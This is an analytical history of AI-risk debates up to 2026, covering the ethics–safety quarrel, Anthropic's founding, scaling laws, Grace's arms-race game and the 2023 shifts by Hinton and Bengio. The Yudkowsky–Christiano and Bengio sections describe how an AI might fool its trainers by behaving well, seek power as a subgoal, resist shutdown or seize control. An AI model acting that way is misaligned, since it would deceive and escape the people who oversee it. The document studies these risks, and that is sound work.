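The quarrel became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support. Within days, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* objected that the harms from AI "are real and present" and come from people and companies that deploy it. The statement agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, but called them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. It asked regulators to deal with exploited workers, data taken without permission, synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. In Reuters' *AI experts disown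 Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

They called the race to build larger models "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", a description that many supporters of the pause could have accepted, but they objected to the letter's reason for stopping.

The division reflected an older charge, which researchers had made in various forms since at least 2016, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books like Bostrom's made superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this didn't make it the greatest risk. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a June 2023 editorial in Nature that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital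 Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, though it added that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

Häggström, a safety researcher, gives his side's reply. He expected to find both sides telling each other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from ethics researchers. He bases this on his own reading and conversations. Bristow and colleagues give examples of contempt from the safety side, such as supporters dismissing bias as a "pet issue".

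His better argument is that attention need not be a fixed quantity. If fear of extinction makes people take AI's effects on society more seriously, ethics concerns such as bias and surveillance could get more attention than before. Whether that happens is an empirical question.

The distraction charge also depends on whether the danger of extinction is real. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent ethics researcher, called it a "ghost story". If she is right, money spent on preventing extinction is wasted even if ethics research loses none, but if the danger is real, that money could be well spent even if ethics research loses some. So people who disagree about the capability and control questions will probably keep disagreeing about distraction, whatever the evidence on attention turns out to be.

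### Testing for distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its present harms or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

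Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing several kinds of harm, how likely each harm was within ten years and how much it would matter. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't lower capability ratings for present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise could easily be chance.

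One result did fit the charge. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third, larger experiment, where people in all groups thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

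These experiments are good evidence that reading a few frightening headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But a participant can raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose what to fund. Hoes and Gilardi didn't measure research funding or lawmakers' time, which were much of what ethics researchers worried about. They also measured the effect of reading five headlines once, which may differ from the effect of a year of news coverage. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes well beyond their findings when it concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

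Häggström cites two earlier studies. Friedrich (2023) found that people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on ethics problems. Grunewald (2023) found that ethics gained substantially on various measures of attention and resources in the months after the open letters of spring 2023. The second study more directly addresses the charge that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from ethics, but ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier and was drawing attention to AI in general. Ethics might have gained even more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

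### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further and criticised the beliefs behind the safety camp. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. A sympathetic column in Prospect describes the first four as versions of the idea that people can overcome the limits of their bodies and minds. Rationalists try to reason better, and their ideas influenced effective altruism and longtermism.

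Bostrom is the critics' main example. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a proponent of the critique describes him as a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s and had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists. The critics trace these movements to eugenics and argue that this origin undermines the case for safety research. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported a similar attack on people behind the pause letter.

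The critics are right that several of these movements shaped the early safety camp. The camp's defenders reply that the acronym TESCREAL runs together distinct ideas, and that an argument about uncontrollable machines is no weaker because some people who make it are wrong about other things. This reply seems correct, since someone who cares nothing for distant generations can still object to a machine that might kill everyone alive. The label also fails to explain the dispute over AI risk, because it covers people on both sides, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who puts p(doom) at zero and has called himself a TESCREAList.

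The critique is more useful about values. Bostrom's 2026 calculation about when to launch superintelligence can give a different answer if it includes future generations, so longtermism can affect which policy a person supports. It is reasonable to ask how many people outside a small circle share that view.

### How separate were the researchers?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the division in *Mind the Gap*, published in December 2025. They picked out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, and calculated that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community.

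The method makes this figure hard to trust. When Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword lists on papers they had labelled by hand, the safety list wrongly matched 41.3% of the papers it should have excluded, and the ethics list 56%. They then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, which worked well, but they still used the keywords to assign each paper to a side. "AI transparency" counts as safety and "transparency" as ethics. A paper about tricking chatbots into breaking their rules counts as safety even if its authors have never worried about extinction.

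Some of the separation follows from the definitions. An author counts as purely safety only if none of their papers contains an ethics keyword. Co-authors share the keywords of their joint papers, so a purely safety author can't have a purely ethics co-author. The links that cross must involve mixed authors, who make up about half of the network, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they assigned these people to a side.

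In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller also attribute more than 85% of the connections between the communities to 5% of papers, but their results are about authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes from one community to the other. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so the network's dependence on a few prolific people has very little to do with the division between safety and ethics.

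A chain of up to five co-authorships connected 23.6% of pairs of researchers within safety, 16.9% of pairs across the two communities and 15.0% of pairs within ethics. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly more closely connected to safety researchers than to each other. The study is better evidence that many people published on both subjects than that the two communities were isolated from each other.

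### Attempts at reconciliation

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that near-term and long-term concerns overlapped and that researchers should connect them. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two sides agree on particular policies without first agreeing on the reasons. Watermarking became one such policy in 2023, when the pause letter and the "Stochastic Parrots" authors both supported it. According to Bristow and colleagues, both communities also think that companies don't take their responsibilities seriously enough, want stronger regulation and fear that flaws built into AI now will be harder to remove later.

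Others have looked for links between the problems the two camps study. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a single decisive catastrophe from smaller harms that add up until a society can no longer recover. In the second case, disinformation or surveillance could be part of an existential risk. Roytburg and Miller suggest that ethics researchers could audit models for bias with the tools safety researchers have developed to examine models' internal workings. They also propose tests that a model would pass only if it both resisted misuse and treated groups fairly.

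All of this works best where one rule or tool serves both sides. It helps less when a foundation can fund only one of two good proposals, one on biased hiring software and one on loss of control, because the choice depends on how likely the foundation thinks loss of control is.

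## The safety camp divides over building frontier models, 2019 to 2022

People who thought loss of control was likely disagreed about whether they should build the most advanced AI systems themselves. The question became pressing because of scaling, the finding that language models improve predictably when developers make them larger and train them on more text with more computing power. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used efficiently in training. Ten times the computing power therefore cut the loss by about 11%.

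Anyone who trusted the trend could expect to get a more capable model by spending more money, without waiting for a new idea. This gave people who feared loss of control a reason to expect the danger sooner. It also gave them a choice that Bostrom's readers hadn't had in 2014, which was whether to join or found a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models of its time.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

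In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. It was trained only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, but it could also summarise and translate a little. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version, because people might use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The post discussed misuse but not loss of control. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who all later helped to found Anthropic, co-wrote the post.

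OpenAI knew that other groups could copy GPT-2 and wanted to give people time to discuss the consequences. It released larger versions in stages and the full model after nine months. By then, researchers at Cornell had found that people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half the size, so OpenAI thought the last step added little risk. Another group had adapted GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists and jihadists, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Some outsiders praised the company for setting a new norm, while others told MIT Technology Review that successful copies had made the secrecy pointless.

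GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and sold access to it as its first commercial product. The journalist Karen Hao later reported that Amodei had wanted to scale up as fast as possible but delay the release, so that OpenAI could use its lead to work on safety. That plan could work only if competitors didn't catch up in the meantime.

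### The departures that founded Anthropic

Amodei had worried about a race for years. In 2017 he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that OpenAI could build a coalition of labs and eventually link it to an international body like NATO. Hedley told The New Yorker, in a passage Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

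The quarrel worsened when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In its charter, OpenAI had promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. According to The New Yorker, as quoted in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei put this promise at the top of a list of safety demands, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed to keep it. Amodei then discovered that the deal let Microsoft block any merger. In memos, Amodei and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever accused Altman of a series of deceptions, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Much of this history comes from people who had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders.

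OpenAI (2020) was friendlier in its public announcement in December 2020, which said that Dario Amodei and a handful of colleagues were leaving for a project that would probably do less product development and more research. Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, connected the split to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft deal. At least nine other employees joined Dario and Daniela Amodei at Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. In a forum discussion, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, one person wondered what alignment research OpenAI had left, and another replied that Jan Leike had just arrived to lead it.

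Some of the safety camp's main donors helped fund Anthropic, a frontier lab. In 2021 it raised its first $124 million from a group led by Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute. The group included Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and the largest donor to effective altruist causes. Anthropic (2021) expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". In April 2022, when it had about 40 staff, it raised another $580 million.

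### The arguments for and against building

Anthropic argued on scientific grounds that some problems can be studied only in large models. It pointed to its own research on abilities that change suddenly as models grow. If dangerous behaviour can also appear suddenly, a researcher with only small models may never see it.

The best evidence for this argument came from training on human preferences, in which people compare a system's outputs and the system learns to produce what they prefer. Paul Christiano, Amodei and others had developed the method in 2017 on video games and simulated robots. In early 2022 OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. They could hardly have learned this without access to GPT-3. But the method also made language models much easier to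 sell, so it also supports the critics' case.

The other argument for building frontier models concerned which companies would lead. In an August 2022 essay, also released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Scott Alexander, a blogger close to the safety camp, compared AI safety to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which members of Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties. He defended this arrangement, arguing that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to the companies most sensitive to criticism. In his hypothetical example, stopping OpenAI from building superintelligence in 2040 meant that Facebook built it in 2044. The four extra years might not be worth it if Facebook was less careful, though he thought a thirty-year delay might change the answer.

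AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* adds that the two sides, unlike oil companies and environmentalists, wanted the same future. Both hoped for a technological utopia and saw AGI as the best tool for reaching it, and they differed mainly on how hard alignment would be.

Critics replied that safety-minded people kept starting the race they feared. OpenAI's founders had started the company partly because they worried about leaving AGI to Google. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI over safety and added a third competitor. Hao reports that after GPT-3, DeepMind put more resources into language models, and researchers at Google and Facebook pressed their managers to do the same. Most of those managers held back until ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022. GPT-3 therefore probably sped up the race, but nobody can say by how much, since another company might have scaled up a few years later.

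The Microsoft deal is better evidence against building, because it bears on whether careful people can influence a company from inside. Amodei was one of OpenAI's most senior researchers and still couldn't protect the promise he cared about most. Anthropic's founders could conclude that they needed their own company, while a critic could conclude that any company that needs billions of dollars will face the same pressure.

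Critics also thought that safety researchers made the labs respectable. If people who fear extinction work at a company, outsiders have less reason to think it reckless, and a young engineer can see a job there as a way to help. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. The dispute continued in 2025, when Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute divided the camp into those who wanted to race to superintelligence safely and those who didn't want to race.

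### "AGI Ruin" and Christiano's reply

Whether a careful lab can help depends on how AI would become dangerous, and in June 2022 two of the camp's best-known theorists published opposing accounts of that. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* lists 43 reasons to expect the first sufficiently powerful AI to kill everyone. He would have settled for an AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people, but thought the field was not on course to build even that.

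*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) begins with 19 points of agreement. Christiano, who had left OpenAI the year before to found an alignment nonprofit, thought there was a good chance that AI systems would deliberately and permanently take power from humans, perhaps in an abrupt coup. According to Alexander, Christiano later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%. The 27 disagreements that follow, several of them about mechanism, are mostly stated without argument, as Christiano admits.

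Yudkowsky argued that developers can't train a system by letting it kill people and then correcting it. They have to train it while it is too weak to be dangerous and hope that it still behaves well once it is strong. He expected that it wouldn't, because some problems appear only at higher levels of ability and a clever system may behave well to fool its trainers. He cited human evolution as a precedent, since natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people invented contraception once they were clever enough.

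Christiano agreed that the first truly dangerous system has to work on the first try, but he thought developers could learn a lot before then. For example, they could study deception in weaker models and keep training as ability rises, so they would never have to rely on one big leap. He preferred a comparison with animal breeding, because breeders choose the traits they want. He expected that humans bred for friendliness would stay friendly at present levels of ability, and perhaps well beyond. This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's precedent, although breeders have never had to judge animals smarter than themselves.

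Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what happens when AI starts to improve AI. Yudkowsky expected sudden gains that would break many safeguards at once. Christiano expected AI to get better at research gradually and to speed up alignment work too. Suppose dangerous AI and the means of controlling it each need ten more years of research at today's pace. If AI doubles the pace of both, both arrive after five years. If it doubles only the pace of work on dangerous AI, that AI arrives with half the safety work undone. Christiano granted that AI might fail to solve alignment, just as humans had. But he thought people could usefully check its proposals, since in almost every field it is much easier to check an answer than to find one. Yudkowsky thought nobody could safely check a plan powerful enough to matter.

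Their third disagreement was over how the danger would end. Yudkowsky believed that some careful developer would have to use AI for a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops everyone else from building a deadly system. His stand-in example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He thought a modest, safe AI would achieve nothing, because Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world six months later. Christiano thought that safe AIs could gradually lower the risk by advancing alignment research and demonstrating the danger convincingly. He added that governments would see a company capable of a pivotal act as a threat to their own existence.

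If Christiano was right, a careful frontier lab could do a lot of good without taking over the world. The later *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* treats the two men as representing opposite tendencies and puts most industry safety staff on Christiano's side. This may be because working at a lab makes people more hopeful, or because hopeful people are more willing to work at one.

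Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano expected much from asking people not to build powerful AI. Yudkowsky wrote that even if all the large developers held back, the world would only gain time unless progress in chips and software stopped everywhere. Christiano called getting developers to hold back a difficult policy problem, of a kind that countries had often failed to solve even when the stakes were obvious.

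### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and effective altruism's most famous donor, led Anthropic's $580 million round. Earlier in 2022 he had launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and had AI risk among its main causes. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw money that it no longer had. The fund's staff had resigned the day before and warned that they probably couldn't pay many of the grants they had promised. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

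FTX's collapse did much less financial damage to Anthropic than to the camp's nonprofits. Anthropic had already received the money in exchange for shares, which FTX's administrators later sold for over $1 billion to help repay its creditors. Researchers who had been counting on FTX grants had to look elsewhere just as Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funded, paused most new longtermist commitments. As a result, the camp probably came to depend more on Moskovitz and on company salaries.

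The damage to its reputation is harder to measure. Bankman-Fried had said he was getting rich to give the money away, and prominent effective altruists had vouched for him. Critics could ask why anyone should trust these people's forecasts about the end of the world when they had misjudged their biggest new donor. Most people can't check the arguments about AI themselves, so they have to rely partly on the judgement of those who make them.

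### Katja Grace on slowing down

Six weeks after the bankruptcy, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) criticised the safety camp for spending about fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine while thinking it unrealistic to ask people not to build a dangerous one. Grace, who ran the research group AI Impacts, had no strong view on whether to slow AI down but thought the first guess should be "probably". Her suggestions included limits on computing power, agreements between labs on when to pause, and persuading researchers to work on something else.

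She gave examples of valuable technologies that people had held back, such as human cloning and strep A vaccines. American regulators had banned human trials of the vaccines for about thirty years, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year. These cases show that restraint is common and that countries can exercise it without a treaty. But neither technology offered military dominance to whoever got it first. Nuclear weapons, also on her list, are a closer comparison, and nine countries have them.

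Grace's most original argument was about the supposed arms race. Two players each own ten units. Building AI costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. But if anyone builds, there is a probability p that both lose everything. Grace worked through a few values of p, and her numbers give these expected results for any value:

| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
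|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

If p is below 45%, a player should build regardless of what the other does, as in an ordinary arms race. If p is above 90%, a player should never build. In between, a player should match the other's choice.

Grace stresses that the game's numbers are invented. In the game, extinction counts as no worse than losing to a rival. If it counted as ten times worse, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to 8%, but the upper one would stay at 90%, because a second builder adds no danger in the game. Someone who put the risk at 15% should then build only if the other player does. So Anthropic's founders and their critics could have agreed about the danger and disagreed only about whether anyone else would hold back.

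In reality, a second builder may well add danger by making both sides hurry. Grace also tried a more detailed model, in which players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of one side's safety work helps the other. With a 7% chance of doom from unaligned AI and a rival who put no effort into safety, a player's best choice was still to put all its effort into safety, because the rival, who would probably win, would then be halfway to a safe system.

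Grace quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who had predicted that any attempt to slow AI by regulation would fail, because voters and businesses like new technology, and would turn AI researchers against the safety camp. Grace replied that many AI researchers were worried too, and that none of them had a right to endanger everyone else. The Future of Life Institute tested both predictions three months later, when it published its pause letter.

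## Hinton, Bengio and the researchers who changed their minds in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Most of the people then warning that AI might end humanity had been doing so for years. In the spring of 2023, some of the scientists who had built the field joined them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for developing neural networks, the technique behind the new chatbots. Hinton and Bengio now said that people might lose control of the technology, while LeCun said they wouldn't.

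### Hinton's argument about digital intelligence

Hinton had worked on neural networks since 1972 and half-time at Google since 2013. At the start of May 2023 he announced that he had resigned and that part of him regretted his life's work (Metz, 2023, *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*). He had long thought that networks handled language worse than people did. He changed his mind in 2022, as Google and OpenAI trained systems on much more text, and began to suspect that what went on inside these systems was "a lot better than what is going on in the brain".

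His main reason was a difference in hardware, which he explained in the abstract of a Cambridge lecture, printed in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). Digital computers can all run the same program in exactly the same way, so a developer can run many identical copies of one network. Each copy reads different text and works out how its weights, or parameters, ought to change. The copies then average their changes. If the weights are w, and k copies propose changes Δ₁ to Δₖ, every copy moves to:

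w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k

When a thousand copies of a network average their updates, each copy learns something from a thousand times as much text as it has read. The gain in skill is smaller than the gain in text, because a network learns less from one averaged update than from a thousand updates in a row.

Brains can't do this because no two are wired the same way, so connection strengths from one would be useless in another. A teacher has to put knowledge into sentences, and the pupil has to learn to produce similar ones, which Hinton called "a slow and painful process". He described this kind of computation as mortal, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. In a later abstract for the University of Bristol's Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture, he wrote that digital systems are millions of times more efficient than people at sharing information.

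Hinton also thought that neural networks stored more knowledge per connection than brains do. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports him saying that the models had far fewer connections than a brain but knew a thousand times as much as a person. Analytics India Magazine quotes his estimate that GPT-4 had about 2% as many connections as the brain. If both estimates are right, each connection in the model holds about 50,000 times as much knowledge as one in a brain (1,000 ÷ 0.02). Hinton took this difference as a sign that the models might learn by a better method than the brain. But he was counting the sort of knowledge that people write down, and a brain also uses its connections to see, move and recognise faces.

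All of this concerns what a digital system could learn, and a system can know a great deal without having goals. Hinton relied on a version of Bostrom's instrumental convergence argument to explain why AI could be dangerous. He expected developers to let AI systems set their own subgoals, and gaining more control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose.

Hinton seems to have resigned from Google because of his age rather than in protest. He was 75 and said the company had acted responsibly. In 2024 he told Galanos, who was recording a history of AI at Edinburgh, that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people. He concentrated on the existential threat because people already recognised the other dangers, while many dismissed this one as science fiction and the models as "just stochastic parrots".

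Hinton also shortened his AI timeline in 2023, from as much as 50 years to between 5 and 20, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. In April 2025 he gave 4 to 19 years for superintelligence and said that AI had developed faster than he expected, PPC Land reported. In calendar years, though, the 2023 forecast ran from 2028 to 2043 and the 2025 forecast from 2029 to 2044, so nearly all of the revision had happened by May 2023.

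### Bengio on rogue AI

Bengio, who led a large AI institute in Montreal, signed the letter calling for a pause that March. He told WNYC Studios that the abilities of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 had risen unexpectedly fast. In May he published his reasoning. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, argues in steps:

1. Brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence in a machine is possible.
2. A computer that learned as well as a human would overtake humans, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read the whole internet.
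3. Developers can already train weaker systems to pursue goals, so a superintelligent system with goals of its own is possible.
4. If those goals didn't reliably include human well-being, the system could do catastrophic harm.
5. Somebody could therefore build a dangerous system as soon as people knew how to build a superintelligent one.

Bengio grants that the possibility of building a dangerous AI doesn't mean anyone will, and the rest of the essay is about who might. The simplest case is one person who wants to kill a great many others and has the knowledge and hardware to build such a system. Armies and companies might also build one by accident, because a system that acts on its own is more useful in a cyberwar or a competitive market. He compares such a system to a corporation whose owners tell it to maximise profit within the law. The corporation finds loopholes and, if it is powerful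 enough, lobbies to change the law.

The argument's weakest point is that if one person can build a rogue superintelligence, governments and companies will probably have very capable systems of their own, which could defend against it. One malicious builder is enough only if attacking is much easier than defending. That seems likely for engineered biological viruses but is much less clear for hacking, where defenders can use the same AI to find and fix security holes first.

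Steps 3 and 4 would have been familiar to anyone who had read Bostrom, and Bengio had signed the 2015 letter on robust and beneficial AI. In another essay that August, he asked why he had not taken the problem seriously before. He thought part of the answer was psychological, since researchers want to feel good about their work and he had seen his own as a benefit to society. He wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (Bengio, 2023) that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

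### Hofstadter's collapsing beliefs

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and self-reference that drew many people into AI. He had thought computers could match human intelligence in principle, but only after hundreds of years. In Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 podcast interview, he described how computers had reached one supposedly unreachable goal after another, first chess, then Go, then translation and answering hard questions in ordinary language. He now guessed that AI might eclipse humanity in five years or in twenty, but said he had no way of knowing. He said he thought about it every day and it depressed him.

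Hofstadter also explained why he rejected the view that language models only shuffle symbols. In the 1960s he had written a program that strung random words into grammatical sentences, and he was sure there was no meaning behind them. He decided that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world consistently over a long time. ChatGPT still produced nonsense, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (4 is a counterexample), but more and more of what it wrote passed his test. The Decoder's *"Gödel, Escher, Bach" author Douglas Hofstadter fears AI* (2023) reported that within weeks he was also warning that people who trusted GPT-4 as an authority would undermine "the very nature of truth". The two worries are compatible, since a system can be unreliable now and still be improving at a frightening rate.

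### LeCun, Mitchell and Ng

LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, saw the same models but called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He expected superintelligence to take decades and to need a different kind of system.

In a March 2023 talk, LeCun gave a mathematical reason for doubting language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and that the model can never get back. An answer n tokens long is then right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and under 1% for 500. The calculation is valid, but it doesn't apply to a model that notices and corrects its mistakes. Models now write long working programs, so either e is tiny or they do recover. LeCun also objected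 that text contains too little about the physical world, which a small child learns about by watching and touching.

He wanted to replace language models with systems that predict the results of possible actions and choose the one that best meets their objectives. Engineers would fix some of those objectives permanently, so that the machine could not trade away the rule against harming people. This would give them a definite place to put a safeguard, but they would still have to write down what counts as harm, which is the part of the control problem that Bostrom thought so hard.

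Hinton told Galanos that LeCun thought people would be able to make AI systems do what they wanted because people had built them. Hinton disagreed, arguing that a useful robot would need some sense of self-preservation to avoid damaging itself, which he saw as "the beginning of a slippery path" to desires of its own. LeCun could reply that a simple rule against falling downstairs, like the rule a thermostat follows, is very different from a will to live. The strength of that reply depends largely on how general the rule has to be.

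Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute and was once Hofstadter's student, asked for better evidence. She argued in the journal Science that July that a high score on a human exam may show little about a machine's abilities, because the machine might have seen the questions in training or be relying on shortcuts that fail when the questions are reworded. Her argument was a good reason to distrust particular headlines about GPT-4, but it was less useful for forecasting, because a model that fails a fair test one year may pass it the next.

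Andrew Ng, whom the worried side had been answering since his remark about Mars, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Hinton replied that his own departure from Google didn't fit the theory. Alexander adds that researchers outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. Both replies address the claim that companies invented the danger, but Ng could still be right that some of them would exploit it, since a company can profit from a rule about a real hazard.

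### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the two sides debated in front of a paying audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark defended the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" against LeCun and Mitchell, according to Munk Dialogues' *Munk Dialogue with AI Debaters* (2023). The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained votes won.

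*Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* records that 67% of the audience supported the motion before the debate and 33% opposed it. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% had changed their opinion by the end, while Global Nerdy reports that the opponents gained 4%. LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion, therefore won the debate by gaining votes, and finished with 36% to 37%.

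Many people could have switched in both directions and still left a net change of only three or four points. The motion was also easy to support, since someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably call that a threat. The audience chose to buy tickets, so the result is weak evidence of what the public thought. It does suggest that two hours of argument between four leading experts changed the minds of very few people who had already formed a view.

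### What persuaded them

These researchers seem to have changed their minds mainly because AI systems had become more capable. Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter all said that recent systems had surprised them, and the arguments they then gave were mostly old. For example, developers had been averaging weight changes across machines for years before Hinton drew his conclusion from the practice.

Between 2015 and 2026, Hinton changed his mind about how soon machines would become more intelligent than people, but he remained doubtful that people could control them. In its 2015 profile of Bostrom, The New Yorker reported him as saying that less intelligent things had no good track record of controlling more intelligent ones, but that he didn't expect machines to reach that point before 2070. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a Forbes Australia article, describes a November 2026 lecture in which he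 repeated the remark about control and said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed.

The example of colleagues probably mattered less. Hofstadter mentioned an interview in which Hinton spoke of regretting his work, but Hofstadter had already told a room of Google engineers in 2014 that AI terrified him. Hinton has credited a Toronto colleague, Roger Grosse, with convincing him that the risks were serious, but LeCun had known Hinton and Bengio for decades and neither changed his mind. He had the same evidence but interpreted it differently. LeCun thought predicting text was a dead end, so a better text predictor was no closer to superintelligence. Hinton thought that learning statistical patterns well enough was a form of understanding, so he saw GPT-4 as major progress toward it.

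The cases of three famous people don't show how many other researchers changed their minds, because journalists covered them for being famous and for changing their minds. Journalists had little reason to write about a little-known researcher who read about GPT-4 and carried on as before. Surveys of researchers are a better guide. The three cases do show that changing one's mind about AI capability doesn't settle one's view on policy. Bengio signed the call for a pause, while Hinton told an audience in May 2023 that stopping might be rational but that it was naive to expect it, because companies and countries were competing.

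### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun by 2026

Hinton still doesn't ask for a halt. In October 2026 he said that companies should have to prove their most advanced models safe before release, as drug companies must with new drugs, and that governments might have only a year or two to prepare, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He has become a little more hopeful about one technical idea, which is to give AI something like a "maternal instinct", though nobody knows how to do that. Fortune reported that he wants developers to do this because a baby is the only example he knows of a less intelligent being that controls a more intelligent one.

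Hinton's probabilities are harder to follow. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, attacked Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% as unscientific and said that all of his predictions had been wrong. Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would replace radiologists within five years certainly was. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reported his answer to Huang in an October 2026 interview, where he said that he was pointing to a risk and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Eight days after that interview appeared, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quoted him as "not a doomer" who saw a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us". The bus comparison would still apply to a 1% risk for most people, and he may have had different outcomes in mind, since AI could take over without killing everyone.

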